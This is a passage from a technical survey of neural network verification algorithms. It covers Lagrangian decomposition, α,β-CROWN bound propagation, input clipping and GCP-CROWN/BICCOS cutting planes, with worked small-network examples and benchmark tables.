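(The two papers put the price on y_B − y_A instead, which reverses the signs of the multipliers.)

With multipliers of 0, disagreement carries no penalty, so both ReLUs reach their maximum of 2 whatever the input is. This gives f ≥ −1, the same bound as interval arithmetic. Multipliers of −1/2 give f ≥ 0, the same bound as the linear program.

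De Palma and colleagues show that the best decomposition bound over all choices of multipliers always equals the minimum of the triangle relaxation, so decomposition can make the relaxation faster to solve but can't improve its bound.

Salman and colleagues showed that keeping the ReLUs exact doesn't help. This follows here because all three corners of the triangle are already on the ReLU's graph.

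### Updating the multipliers

The simplest way to improve the multipliers is to solve the layer problems, see how far the copies disagree, and change each multiplier in proportion:

λ ← λ + step × (y_A − y_B).

Suppose the multipliers in the example start at 0. The solution for both ReLUs is then y_B = 2. Every input is optimal for the input layer's problem, so the solver may pick x1 = x2 = 0, which gives y_A = 0 for both neurons. With a step of 1/4, both multipliers move to −1/2, their optimal value. With a step of 1/2, they move to −1 and the bound falls from −1 to −3. An update can therefore make the bound worse, but the bound always remains valid, and the solver can keep the best one it has found.

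This is a supergradient method, the equivalent of gradient descent for maximizing a function with kinks. Bunel and colleagues also developed a proximal method, which adds a penalty on the squared disagreement and can calculate the best step size. The penalty links the layers again, so each update solves its problem only approximately, by going through the layers one at a time. The proximal method completes about 100 updates in the time the supergradient method takes for 160, but it finds better bounds on average.

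The solver can start from the multipliers that correspond to a bound from a method such as CROWN. De Palma and colleagues prove that every such bound has a corresponding set of multipliers, which one backward pass can compute. In the example, CROWN multiplies each neuron's weight in f (−1) by the slope of the triangle's slanted side (1/2) to get −1/2, so no updates are necessary. In deeper networks, the updates usually improve on CROWN's multipliers.

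### Why stopping early matters

Many linear programming methods give a valid bound only if they run to completion. The dual simplex method gives valid bounds before it finishes, but each iteration takes a long time on a large network. Bunel and colleagues stopped Gurobi at its first iteration past the time that 400 proximal updates took. Stopping early made the bounds much worse and saved little time.

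Decomposition can stop after any update, which is useful in branch and bound because a rough bound is often enough to discard a branch. De Palma and colleagues' verifier, BaDNB, starts with few updates per node. Deeper in the tree, splits tend to improve the bound less, so BaDNB switches to more updates per node once it estimates that they will improve the bound more per unit of time than another split.

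A new branch can also start from its parent's multipliers. They may no longer be the best after the split, but they still give a valid bound. The GPU can also process many branches at once (200 or 300 in the 2020 experiments).

### Experiments from 2020 and 2021

Both papers tested the solver in an existing branch-and-bound method called BaBSR, which splits ReLUs and originally used Gurobi to solve the triangle relaxation at each node. The networks were three convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs, trained for provable robustness. The table shows the 2021 results on 100 properties per network, with a one-hour limit for each property. Each cell gives the average time in seconds, counting a timeout as an hour, followed by the share of properties that timed out.

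| Method | 3,172 ReLUs | 6,244 ReLUs | 6,756 ReLUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gurobi on the whole mixed-integer program | 2,582 (57%) | 1,703 (38%) | 1,831 (25%) |
| BaBSR with Gurobi's linear programs | 1,352 (25%) | 1,237 (17%) | 783 (7%) |
| BaBSR with one-pass bounds | 2,418 (66%) | 3,043 (84%) | 2,055 (53%) |
| BaBSR with an earlier dual method | 813 (20%) | 639 (13%) | 257 (4%) |
| BaBSR with decomposition, supergradient | 776 (19%) | 562 (12%) | 229 (3%) |
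| BaBSR with decomposition, proximal | 809 (20%) | 499 (10%) | 207 (3%) |
| BaDNB | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) |

(The one-pass bounds are the better of CROWN and a similar method by Wong and Kolter.)

BaBSR processed subproblems 40 to 80 times faster with the proximal solver than with Gurobi, but its total time fell only by a factor of 1.7 to 3.8. The proximal solver's bounds were slightly looser because it stopped early, so BaBSR needed more subproblems. The one-pass bounds were faster still per subproblem, but they were so loose that most properties timed out.

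The 2020 paper reported larger speedups over Gurobi, by a factor of about 3 to 8. Its Gurobi baseline ran on a single CPU and solved one subproblem at a time, while the baseline in the 2021 version used six cores in parallel. This difference in hardware use probably accounts for some of the original advantage, though the two papers also used different sets of properties.

Most of the improvement also came from using a dual method on a GPU, rather than from decomposition in particular. The earlier dual method in the table, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2018, has separate multipliers for the weighted sums and the ReLUs. The two methods have the same best possible bound, but Bunel and colleagues proved that if decomposition reuses that method's multipliers for the weighted sums, its bound is at least as tight. This advantage is small in the table, and on the smallest network the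 proximal method and the 2018 method were about equally fast.

BaDNB's further gains came from changes to the rest of the search. On the smallest network, a better rule for choosing which ReLU to split cut the average time from 823 to 546 seconds. Using CROWN to bound the hidden neurons cut it to 385 seconds, and computing those bounds only once, at the top of the tree, cut it to 329. Automatically choosing the number of updates brought it down to 309.

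These other changes mattered even more on two larger photograph classifiers. On the network with 16,643 ReLUs, replacing Gurobi with the proximal solver only reduced BaBSR's timeouts from 26% to 22%, while BaDNB timed out on 5% of properties. On the network with 49,411 ReLUs, the corresponding timeout rates were 36%, 34% and 14%. Gurobi's mixed-integer runs timed out on 26% of properties on the smaller network and 38% on the larger. These runs used fast bounds for the hidden neurons, without optimization-based tightening, so they don't show the best a mixed-integer solver could do.

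Later verifiers such as β-CROWN kept the multipliers but moved them into bound propagation. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) takes its lower bounds from β-CROWN and uses BaDNB's splitting rule as the baseline for its own. BaDNB's rule, filtered smart branching, selects at most two promising ReLUs in each layer, computes quick bounds for both sides of each split, and chooses the ReLU for which the smaller of the two bounds is largest.

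### Adding the stronger inequalities

To give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation allows, a dual method needs a tighter relaxation. The convex hull inequalities of Anderson and colleagues provide one, but a neuron with n inputs has 2^n of them, and each needs its own multiplier. The inequalities also involve the individual outputs of the previous layer, so comparing three corners per neuron no longer solves the layer problems.

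*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2024) therefore derives a different dual. It assigns a Lagrange multiplier to every constraint except the lower and upper bounds on each variable. Minimizing is then easy again, because each variable goes to one of its bounds, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

Their Active Set solver avoids the 2^n multipliers by leaving nearly all of them at zero:

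1. It starts with only the big-M constraints and improves their multipliers.
2. It uses the linear-time search of Anderson and colleagues to find the most violated hull inequality for each neuron at the current solution.
3. It adds multipliers for those inequalities and continues updating, setting any multiplier that becomes negative back to zero.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for as long as time and memory allow.

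For the two-neuron network, the hull inequalities a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2 are again enough. With a multiplier of 1 on each, the objective becomes

3 − a1 − a2 + (a1 − 1 − x2) + (a2 − 1 + x2) = 1.

This is the true minimum. The bound is valid because both terms in parentheses are zero or negative for the real network, so adding them cannot raise the objective.

Memory limits how many inequalities Active Set can use, because each time it adds inequalities to a layer, it must store one new multiplier per neuron. A second solver, Saddle Point, needs memory proportional only to the network's size, but it searches a restricted set of multipliers and may miss the best ones. De Palma and colleagues report that both solvers found better bounds than off-the-shelf solvers in a tenth of the time.

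They also found that the original inequalities do not use separately computed pre-activation bounds, so the resulting relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation it was meant to improve on. Their version adds the usual big-M constraints with the best available bounds l and u.

*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) strengthens the layer problems. Ordinary decomposition lets each y_B take any value between its bounds, independently of the other neurons. The paper instead restricts a layer's pre-activations to a zonotope, the shape produced by applying a linear map to a box. This preserves some of the dependence between neurons.

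In the two-neuron network, the zonotope is the diamond |y1| + |y2| ≤ 2. Within it, the two ReLU outputs sum to at most 2, so f ≥ 1 even with multipliers of 0. But minimizing exactly over a zonotope and a layer of ReLUs is itself hard, so Jordan and colleagues relax that problem too. They report bounds that are tighter and faster to compute than those from linear programming or earlier Lagrangian methods.

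### Linear programming on GPUs

*Clip-and-Verify* also uses multipliers to tighten neuron bounds during the search. BaDNB saved time by computing these bounds only once, but such bounds do not reflect the constraints that each split places on the inputs. Bound propagation provides a linear function of the input that bounds each neuron, and each split provides a linear constraint on the input. *Clip-and-Verify* minimizes the function over the input box subject to that constraint.

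With one constraint, this problem has one multiplier, and the bound is a piecewise linear function of that multiplier, with a single peak. The verifier finds the peak exactly by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

A round of this took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to 10 dual simplex iterations. The mean errors were similar, at 0.00085 for the GPU method and 0.0007 for Gurobi.

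General-purpose linear programming solvers have also started to use GPUs. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, which alternates gradient steps on the variables with gradient steps on the multipliers. These steps mostly multiply matrices by vectors, which GPUs do quickly, whereas simplex and interior-point methods solve systems of equations. *H-PDLP* (2026), another gradient-based solver, is competitive with other CPU and GPU solvers on standard benchmarks. It still falls short mainly at the strictest accuracy settings, and insufficient accuracy is the usual objection to gradient-based solvers.

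Verification can often tolerate lower accuracy. If the relaxation's minimum is 0.5, a valid bound of 0.4 also proves the property. An approximate solution may violate some constraints slightly, so it may not give a valid bound directly. But every variable in a verification problem has finite limits, so a verifier can take the solver's multipliers, set each variable to its worst limit, and obtain a bound that is valid apart from rounding errors.

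A branch-and-bound verifier also has to solve many similar linear programs. *B$^3$-PWL* (2026) solves linear programs in batches on a GPU as the main step of an exact branch and bound for a related class of problems, optimization with piecewise linear functions. It is not a neural network verifier, and it contrasts its approach with α,β-CROWN, which gets its bounds from bound propagation.

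## Branch and bound on a GPU with α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN is a verifier that runs its own branch and bound on a GPU. It bounds each branch by passing linear functions through the network, without a linear programming solver. The name covers three methods that build on each other: CROWN computes a bound, α-CROWN improves it by gradient ascent, and β-CROWN adds the information from the branching decisions.

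### CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

αy ≤ a ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the slanted side of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α, and any α from 0 to 1 is valid because max(0, y) is never below αy. The triangle relaxation uses the lower lines for α = 0 and α = 1 together, while CROWN can use only one.

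CROWN then works backward from the output. To find a lower bound on f, it replaces each neuron's output a with the lower line if a's coefficient is positive and with the upper line if it is negative. This gives a linear function of the last hidden layer's pre-activations. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes that sum and repeats the process until only the inputs are left. The minimum of the resulting linear function over the box is the lower bound.

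In the two-neuron network, f = 3 − ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2), both coefficients are negative, and the upper line is a ≤ y/2 + 1. So

f ≥ 3 − (y1/2 + 1) − (y2/2 + 1) = 1 − (y1 + y2)/2 = 1 − x1 ≥ 0.

Interval arithmetic gave only −1 because it turned y1 and y2 into numbers too early. CROWN keeps them as functions of the inputs until the end, so x2 cancels. Here the result equals the linear program's bound, but in deeper networks CROWN is usually looser.

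The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN first computes bounds on the hidden neurons. It works layer by layer, treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output.

### Tuning the slopes

The slope α had no effect in that example, but it does affect the upper bound on the same f. For that bound, CROWN uses the lower lines, which gives f ≤ 3 − α1·y1 − α2·y2. The maximum of the right-hand side over the box is 3 plus twice the larger slope. The bound is 5 with both slopes at 1, and 3, the true maximum of f, with both at 0.

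CROWN sets the slopes with a quick rule. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced α-CROWN, which instead tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, using the same software that trains networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop tuning after any number of steps.

With fixed bounds on the hidden neurons, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound. But Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can also do better than a linear program built in the usual way, with hidden bounds from an untuned method. The hidden bounds l and u depend on slopes too, so gradient ascent can tighten them at the same time as the final bound. A linear programming solver can't do this, because the problem stops being linear once l and u become variables. In one of their tests, α-CROWN quickly overtook the linear program. A new linear program that started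 from the tuned hidden bounds was then slightly tighter again. (Solving a linear program for every hidden neuron would also be at least as tight, but that is OBBT, with all its cost.)

### A multiplier for each split

When a branch fixes a neuron to be on, its ReLU becomes a = y and needs no relaxation. The branch also adds the constraint y ≥ 0, which rules out some inputs, but CROWN cannot use this constraint.

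Suppose we want to minimize x1, with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 0, on a branch where x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Since x2 is never positive, x1 can't be negative on this branch, so the minimum is 0. CROWN looks only at the box and returns −1. β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, developed, instead minimizes

x1 − β(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)x1 − βx2

for some multiplier β ≥ 0. The second term is smallest at x2 = 0, so the bound is −|1 − β|. It is −1 at β = 0, −1/2 at β = 1/2, and 0 at β = 1. At β = 2 it is back to −1.

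In general, the method subtracts βy for each neuron that the branch fixes on and adds βy for each neuron that it fixes off. Within the branch these terms are never positive, so they can't push the bound above the true minimum for any β ≥ 0. CROWN's backward pass adds one term when it reaches each of these neurons, which takes almost no extra computation. When every β is 0, the method is plain CROWN.

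Wang and colleagues proved that with fixed hidden bounds and the best α and β, the result equals the minimum of the linear program that includes the split constraints. β-CROWN is therefore another way to solve the linear program that older verifiers solved with Gurobi. It normally takes only a few gradient steps, so it returns a somewhat looser lower bound much sooner.

Not every problem needs the multipliers. The three leaves that proved f ≥ 1 for the two-neuron network all close with β = 0.

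### Why the search is complete

Plain CROWN is not complete, because it can remain inconclusive even after every unstable neuron has been split. Xu and colleagues proved this with an example network. The problem arises when splits contradict each other. If one split requires x < 0 and another requires x − 1/2 ≥ 0, no input satisfies both, but CROWN still computes a bound for the empty branch, and that bound may be negative. Xu and colleagues' verifier therefore switched to linear programs when it had nothing left to split or had accumulated 12,000 branches.

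β-CROWN can detect the contradiction itself. Giving both splits the same multiplier adds βx − β(x − 1/2) = β/2 to the bound. This grows without limit as β grows, so the bound eventually rises above zero and the verifier drops the branch.

If a branch contains inputs and every unstable neuron is split, the network is linear there, so no relaxation error remains and the best multipliers give the exact minimum. If that minimum is above zero, the branch is proven. Otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample. The search must end because the neurons have finitely many on/off patterns. This argument assumes the best multipliers and exact arithmetic, but α,β-CROWN takes a limited number of gradient steps in floating point.

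### Thousands of branches per second

All branches share the network's weights and differ only in their splits, neuron bounds, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can run the backward pass for many of them at once. Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 or 400, depending on the network. Early in the search, when too few branches are open to fill a batch, the verifier can split one branch on several neurons together, which for eight neurons gives 256 branches.

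Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on the three photograph classifiers from the previous section, with an hour per property. These are the averages for the network with 3,172 ReLUs:

| Method | Time (s) | Branches | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaBSR with linear programs | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN without split multipliers | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| Active Set (hull inequalities) | 382 | 12,005 | 7% |
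| BaDNB | 309 | 38,239 | 7% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR splitting rule | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, filtered smart branching | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

The linear programming version handled one branch about every 2.3 seconds, while β-CROWN with the same splitting rule handled about 2,250 per second, roughly 5,000 times as many. In the worst case, though, each further level of splits doubles the number of branches, so β-CROWN loses this advantage if its looser bounds make the tree more than about 12 levels deeper.

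The total time fell by a factor of about 10. Even this probably overstates the GPU's advantage, because Wang and colleagues took the competing figures from earlier papers, which used varying hardware. The previous section's six-core run of the same linear programming method took only 1,352 seconds.

A generic solver, by contrast, spends much longer on each node, solving the linear program fully and adding cuts to try to reduce the number of nodes. Active Set, a GPU method, takes a similar approach. It used a tighter relaxation and visited about 40 times fewer branches than β-CROWN with the BaBSR rule, but still took longer.

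A verifier that computes bounds faster can also need fewer branches. On the network with 6,756 ReLUs, β-CROWN with the BaBSR rule needed an average of 205 branches and 6 seconds. The linear programming version averaged 401 branches, counting the 39% of properties on which it timed out. β-CROWN probably needed fewer because it had better bounds on the hidden neurons.

β-CROWN also works as an incomplete verifier, since its lower bound is valid whenever the search stops. Wang and colleagues compared it with SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier that needs two to three hours on a GPU for a single property. On one digit classifier, SDP-FO verified 43.4% of 200 images. β-CROWN verified 70.5%, in an average of 21 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%. Within each branch, β-CROWN is still subject to the limit of the triangle relaxation. It gets past that limit because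 every split removes a triangle.

### What to split

To choose a neuron, BaBSR estimates how much splitting each one would improve the bound and picks the one with the highest estimate. One part of its score is

c · (−ul)/(u − l),

where −c is the coefficient of the neuron's output in the backward pass. The fraction is the triangle's error at y = 0. If the coefficient is positive, the score is zero, because the triangle's upper side then does no harm. A neuron with l = −2 and u = 2 scores c, while one with l = −0.1 and u = 2 scores about 0.1c because it is already almost stable.

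Switching from BaBSR to filtered smart branching, BaDNB's rule, cut β-CROWN's average time in the table nearly in half.

The verifier can split the input box instead of a neuron. Halving the range of one input gives two smaller boxes, on which all neuron bounds tighten, and CROWN can compute bounds on each box without any multipliers. This works well when there are few inputs. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 boxes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the same step would give 2^3072 boxes, and halving only a few of the inputs hardly changes the bounds. Verifiers therefore split neurons for images.

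Input splitting is not quite complete, because the search may go on forever if the true minimum is exactly zero. If the minimum is above zero, a finite number of boxes is enough, since CROWN's error shrinks as the boxes do.

### Clipping the input region

Implementations of β-CROWN compute the bounds of hidden neurons only once, as BaDNB does. They could in principle retune all of these bounds in every branch, but this takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where recomputing the bounds can take 10 seconds per branch.

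A small example from the paper shows what the old bounds cost. The network is

- y1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6
- y2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7
- f = ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2)

with x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1, and the task is to prove f ≥ 0. Over the whole box, y2 lies between −13 and 5. On the branch y1 ≤ 0, the first neuron is off, and y2 can't actually exceed −3, so the second neuron is off too and f = 0. But as long as the triangle for the second neuron still runs from −13 to 5, it allows an output of 50/18 at y2 = −3. Even the best multiplier then gives only f ≥ −2.8, and the verifier has to split again.

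*Clip-and-Verify* uses the split to update the bounds in two ways. One is relaxed clipping, which shrinks the input box. To limit each input, it sets the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy and solves for that input. Here y1 ≤ 0 forces x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 5/7. On that smaller box y2 is at most −2.7, so the second neuron is off and the branch is proven. The smaller box can tighten the bounds on every hidden neuron. The verifier has stored a linear function of the inputs for each neuron and only has to evaluate it again, which takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10 on the larger network above.

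Complete clipping bounds a neuron directly under the constraint, using the search over multipliers described in the previous section, and here it finds the exact limit of −3. Relaxed clipping is generally looser because its box may also contain inputs that the constraint rules out. However, it needs only one new box for the whole network, while complete clipping has to treat each neuron separately.

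Neither method has to search for constraints, because each neuron split supplies one. For a neuron deeper in the network, the split constraint isn't linear in the inputs, but CROWN has already found a linear function of the inputs that bounds the neuron's pre-activation y from above. If y ≥ 0, that function must also be at least zero, which gives a linear constraint on the inputs.

When the verifier splits inputs, it gets the constraint from a failed proof. If the constant in the two-neuron network is 2.5 instead of 3, the true minimum is 0.5. CROWN then gives f ≥ 0.5 − x1. This doesn't prove the property on the full box, but it does wherever x1 < 0.5, so only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain to be checked. On that smaller box, both neurons range from −0.5 to 2, and a second pass gives f ≥ 1.7 − 1.6·x1 ≥ 0.1, which proves the property without a split.

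### How much clipping saves

The paper reports results for input splitting on three competition benchmarks: ACAS Xu, lsnc (the stability of neural controllers) and nn4sys (networks used inside computer systems). Each cell gives the number of subproblems in millions and the total time in seconds for the verified instances.

| Method | lsnc | ACAS Xu | nn4sys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 142.3 (115) | 7.2 (281) | 4.4 (1,581) |
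| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 (99) | 3.1 (151) | 2.7 (1,194) |
| Relaxed clipping after each split | 66.4 (98) | 2.6 (150) | 2.3 (1,166) |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 (84) | 1.5 (169) | 2.1 (2,846) |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but took almost twice as long as running without clipping.

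The time saved on ACAS Xu is also doubtful. The paper's per-instance times for the search without clipping add up to about 160 seconds, not 281, which would leave hardly any saving. In the same figures, one instance accounts for 5.5 million of the 7.2 million subproblems. All versions took about a second on the easy instances. Clipping did help on the hardest instance, which took 7 seconds with complete clipping and timed out without it.

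Clipping gives the clearest gains on much harder problems. For a controller that keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, the search without clipping did not finish in three days. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion subproblems, and with complete clipping it finished in 22 hours after 1.1 billion. On a larger region of states, only the search with complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

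The same pattern appears on a smaller scale for image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, clipping cut the average number of subproblems from 1,536 to 153 and the average time from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds. It raised the number of verified instances from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on Tiny ImageNet. Adding BICCOS, which generates cutting planes, raised these totals to 131 and 144.

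Complete clipping pays off only if the verifier limits it to the neurons that matter. *Clip-and-Verify* ranks them with the BaBSR score above. The results on one photograph classifier were:

| Neurons tightened | Images verified | Average subproblems | Average time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84 | 6,109 | 4.2 |
| Top 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.2 |
| Top 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.8 |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.2 |

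The paper also tried replacing its own multiplier search with PDLP, a GPU-oriented linear programming solver that suits one huge linear program better than millions of small ones. Even with 20 iterations, PDLP reported no solution in 38% of calls, and each call took about 6 seconds, compared with 0.003 seconds for clipping. Unfinished multipliers can still give a valid bound, so the failure rate overstates the problem, but PDLP would still be much slower.

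### Where a mixed-integer solver still runs

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer program. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the neuron bounds in that program come from α-CROWN and that α,β-CROWN needs a Gurobi license for certain benchmarks.

A mixed-integer solver can also tighten bounds before the search begins. Wang and colleagues tested this on fully connected digit classifiers with 5 or 8 layers of 100 or 200 neurons. They spent 80% of the time budget on integer programs that tightened some of the hidden-layer bounds, and the rest on branch and bound with β-CROWN. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, the combination verified 69.9% of 1,000 images, compared with 51.0% for the multi-neuron verifier PRIMA and 16.0% for CROWN alone.

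Such networks are hard for branch and bound alone, as Liao and colleagues also found with a 500-ReLU classifier, but the networks are small enough that the verifier can practically solve integer programs for individual neurons.

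## Cutting planes made for neural networks

β-CROWN's multipliers handle only one kind of extra constraint, the sign of a single neuron's pre-activation. Generic solvers also add cutting planes that link many neurons, which can make large parts of the search tree unnecessary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended bound propagation so that it accepts such cuts too. Their method, GCP-CROWN, is part of α,β-CROWN.

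### How a cut enters bound propagation

A cut can involve the pre-activations y, outputs a and binary variables z of neurons in any layers. With coefficients h, g and q, it has the form

h·y + g·a + q·z ≤ d.

The verifier adds β(h·y + g·a + q·z − d) to the objective, with a multiplier β ≥ 0. The real network satisfies the cut, so the bound stays valid, as with β-CROWN's split terms. The backward pass adds βg to the coefficients of the outputs and βh to those of the pre-activations. Gradient ascent then tunes β and the slopes α together.

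In the two-neuron network, where f = 3 − a1 − a2, the two outputs never sum to more than 2, so a1 + a2 ≤ 2 is a valid cut. The objective becomes

3 − a1 − a2 + β(a1 + a2 − 2) = 3 − 2β − (1 − β)(a1 + a2).

CROWN's upper lines give a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so for β between 0 and 1, the bound is 3 − 2β − 3(1 − β) = β. It rises from 0, the bound without the cut, to the true minimum of 1.

Cuts that involve z need an extra step because the triangle relaxation no longer contains z. GCP-CROWN uses the two big-M constraints that together give the triangle's slanted side, a ≤ uz and a ≤ y − l(1 − z), and combines them with weights that depend on the cut's multiplier. If no cut involves z, the result is the usual slanted side.

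### Cuts from a generic solver

Zhang and colleagues took their cuts from CPLEX, a generic solver, because Gurobi cannot export the ones it finds. They turned off branching in CPLEX so that it only generated cuts. These cuts apply to the whole problem, so they are valid in every branch.

CPLEX runs on the CPU while the branch-and-bound search runs on the GPU, and the search picks up new cuts at every iteration. If there are no cuts, the method is the same as β-CROWN. The search handles the easiest branches first, so CPLEX has time to find stronger cuts before the search reaches the harder ones.

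The table shows results for the three CIFAR-10 classifiers from the previous sections, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. Each cell gives the average time in seconds, the average number of branches and the share of timeouts.

| Method | 3,172 ReLUs | 6,244 ReLUs | 6,756 ReLUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β-CROWN | 118 / 208,018 / 3% | 78 / 116,913 / 2% | 5.7 / 41 / 0% |
| Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds | 336 / 8,523 / 3% | 204 / 2,030 / 0% | 77 / 1,364 / 0% |
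| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 / 2,581 / 0% | 3.0 / 2,095 / 0% | 3.9 / 111 / 0% |

On the smallest network, GCP-CROWN was 29 times faster than β-CROWN on average, but most of that difference comes from three properties on which β-CROWN timed out. Those timeouts account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average. On the other 97 properties, it took about 10.5 seconds each. The cuts therefore help most on the few hardest problems.

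This is clearer on a harder set of 30 instances from the 2021 competition. The best competition entries verified 11 of them, and Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds verified 15. Zhang and colleagues found that Gurobi often needed little branching on these problems because its cuts were effective. GCP-CROWN verified 23, and attacks had shown that at most 27 were verifiable.

However, GCP-CROWN only works if CPLEX can process the network. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, tested GCP-CROWN on classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two sets of photographs with more classes than CIFAR-10. On networks of this kind, with 5.4 million to over 30 million parameters, CPLEX could not solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts. GCP-CROWN therefore did no better than β-CROWN.

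### Cuts from proven branches

Zhou and colleagues developed BICCOS, which gets its cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Once the verifier has proven a branch, no counterexample can have that branch's combination of neuron states. If the branch fixes the neurons in a set P on and those in a set N off, the cut is

Σ_{i in P} z_i − Σ_{i in N} z_i ≤ |P| − 1.

The excluded combination makes the left-hand side equal to |P|, which violates the cut. Changing the state of any neuron in P or N lowers the left-hand side by 1, so every other combination satisfies the cut.

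Unlike the cuts from CPLEX, these cuts also remove inputs that the real network can receive. This is harmless because the verifier has already proven the property for those inputs. The new lower bound applies only to the remaining inputs, but that is enough to complete the proof.

Suppose we want to prove f > 0.5 for the two-neuron network. On the branch y1 ≤ 0, the first neuron is off and f ≥ 1, so the verifier has proven this branch. Any counterexample must therefore have z1 = 1, which gives the cut z1 ≥ 1. The branch y2 ≤ 0 gives the cut z2 ≥ 1 in the same way. With both neurons on, f = 3 − 2·x1 ≥ 1, so there is no counterexample.

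GCP-CROWN can reach this conclusion without splitting the remaining problem. Give both cuts the same multiplier β, between 0 and 2. Combining the big-M constraints for the first neuron gives

−a1 + β(1 − z1) ≥ −(2 + β)/4 · y1 − 1 + β/2.

At β = 0 this is the usual slanted side, and at β = 2 the right-hand side is −y1, as if the neuron were on. Adding the same inequality for the second neuron gives a lower bound of β/2 on the objective, so β = 2 is enough to prove the property. With only one of the two cuts, the bound would stay at 0.

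The original GCP-CROWN could give wrong results here because it relied on the search never fixing a z that appears in a cut. Zhou and colleagues corrected this by treating the z of a split neuron as a constant, which lets all branches share one list of cuts.

### Shortening the cuts

A cut taken directly from a proven branch has no effect on the rest of the same search tree. Every other open branch took the opposite state from the proven one at some split, so it already satisfies the cut.

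For example, suppose the search splits the first neuron, then splits the second in the branch where the first is on. It proves the branch with z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, which gives the cut z1 − z2 ≤ 0. The only open branch left has z2 = 1, where the cut always holds.

BICCOS therefore tries to remove neurons from the combination. In this example, it can drop the first neuron, because y2 ≤ 0 alone gives f ≥ 1. The cut becomes z2 ≥ 1, which is stronger and applies whatever the state of the first neuron. In a larger tree, a shortened cut can tighten the bounds of many branches that have not yet split the cut's neurons.

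Testing every subset of neurons would take too long, so BICCOS uses a heuristic for each proven branch:

1. It scores each neuron by how much the lower bound rose when the search split it.
2. It keeps every neuron whose split has a positive multiplier, since the bound depends on that split.
3. It drops the other neurons if their scores are in the lower half.
4. It recomputes the bound with the remaining splits and adds the shorter cut if they still prove the property.

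BICCOS also merges cuts where possible. For instance, z1 + z2 ≤ 1 and z1 − z2 ≤ 0 together imply z1 = 0 for either value of z2. The procedure could repeat until no more neurons can be removed, but the experiments used only one round per branch, and only during the first 40 iterations of the search. BICCOS also explores branches near the top of the tree first, because a branch with few splits gives a cut with few variables even before any neurons are removed.

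Before the main search, BICCOS can also run a multi-tree search, which builds several small trees that split different neurons first. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others. In the two-neuron example, one tree splits the first neuron and another splits the second. Together they produce both cuts, and the original problem then needs no further splits. In the experiments, this phase had five rounds, each turning the 50 most promising branches into 400 new ones. BICCOS then continues with the tree it has expanded most often and keeps the cuts from all the trees.

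### How much the cuts help

Zhou and colleagues tested the components on ten benchmarks. Seven test digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, most of them trained to resist attacks, on 200 images each. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks are much larger, with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of instances verified. The default "automatic" version adds the multi-tree search and CPLEX's cuts when the problem's size seems to justify them.

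| Benchmark | β-CROWN | CPLEX cuts | BICCOS cuts | BICCOS with multi-tree search | Automatic | Limit from attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
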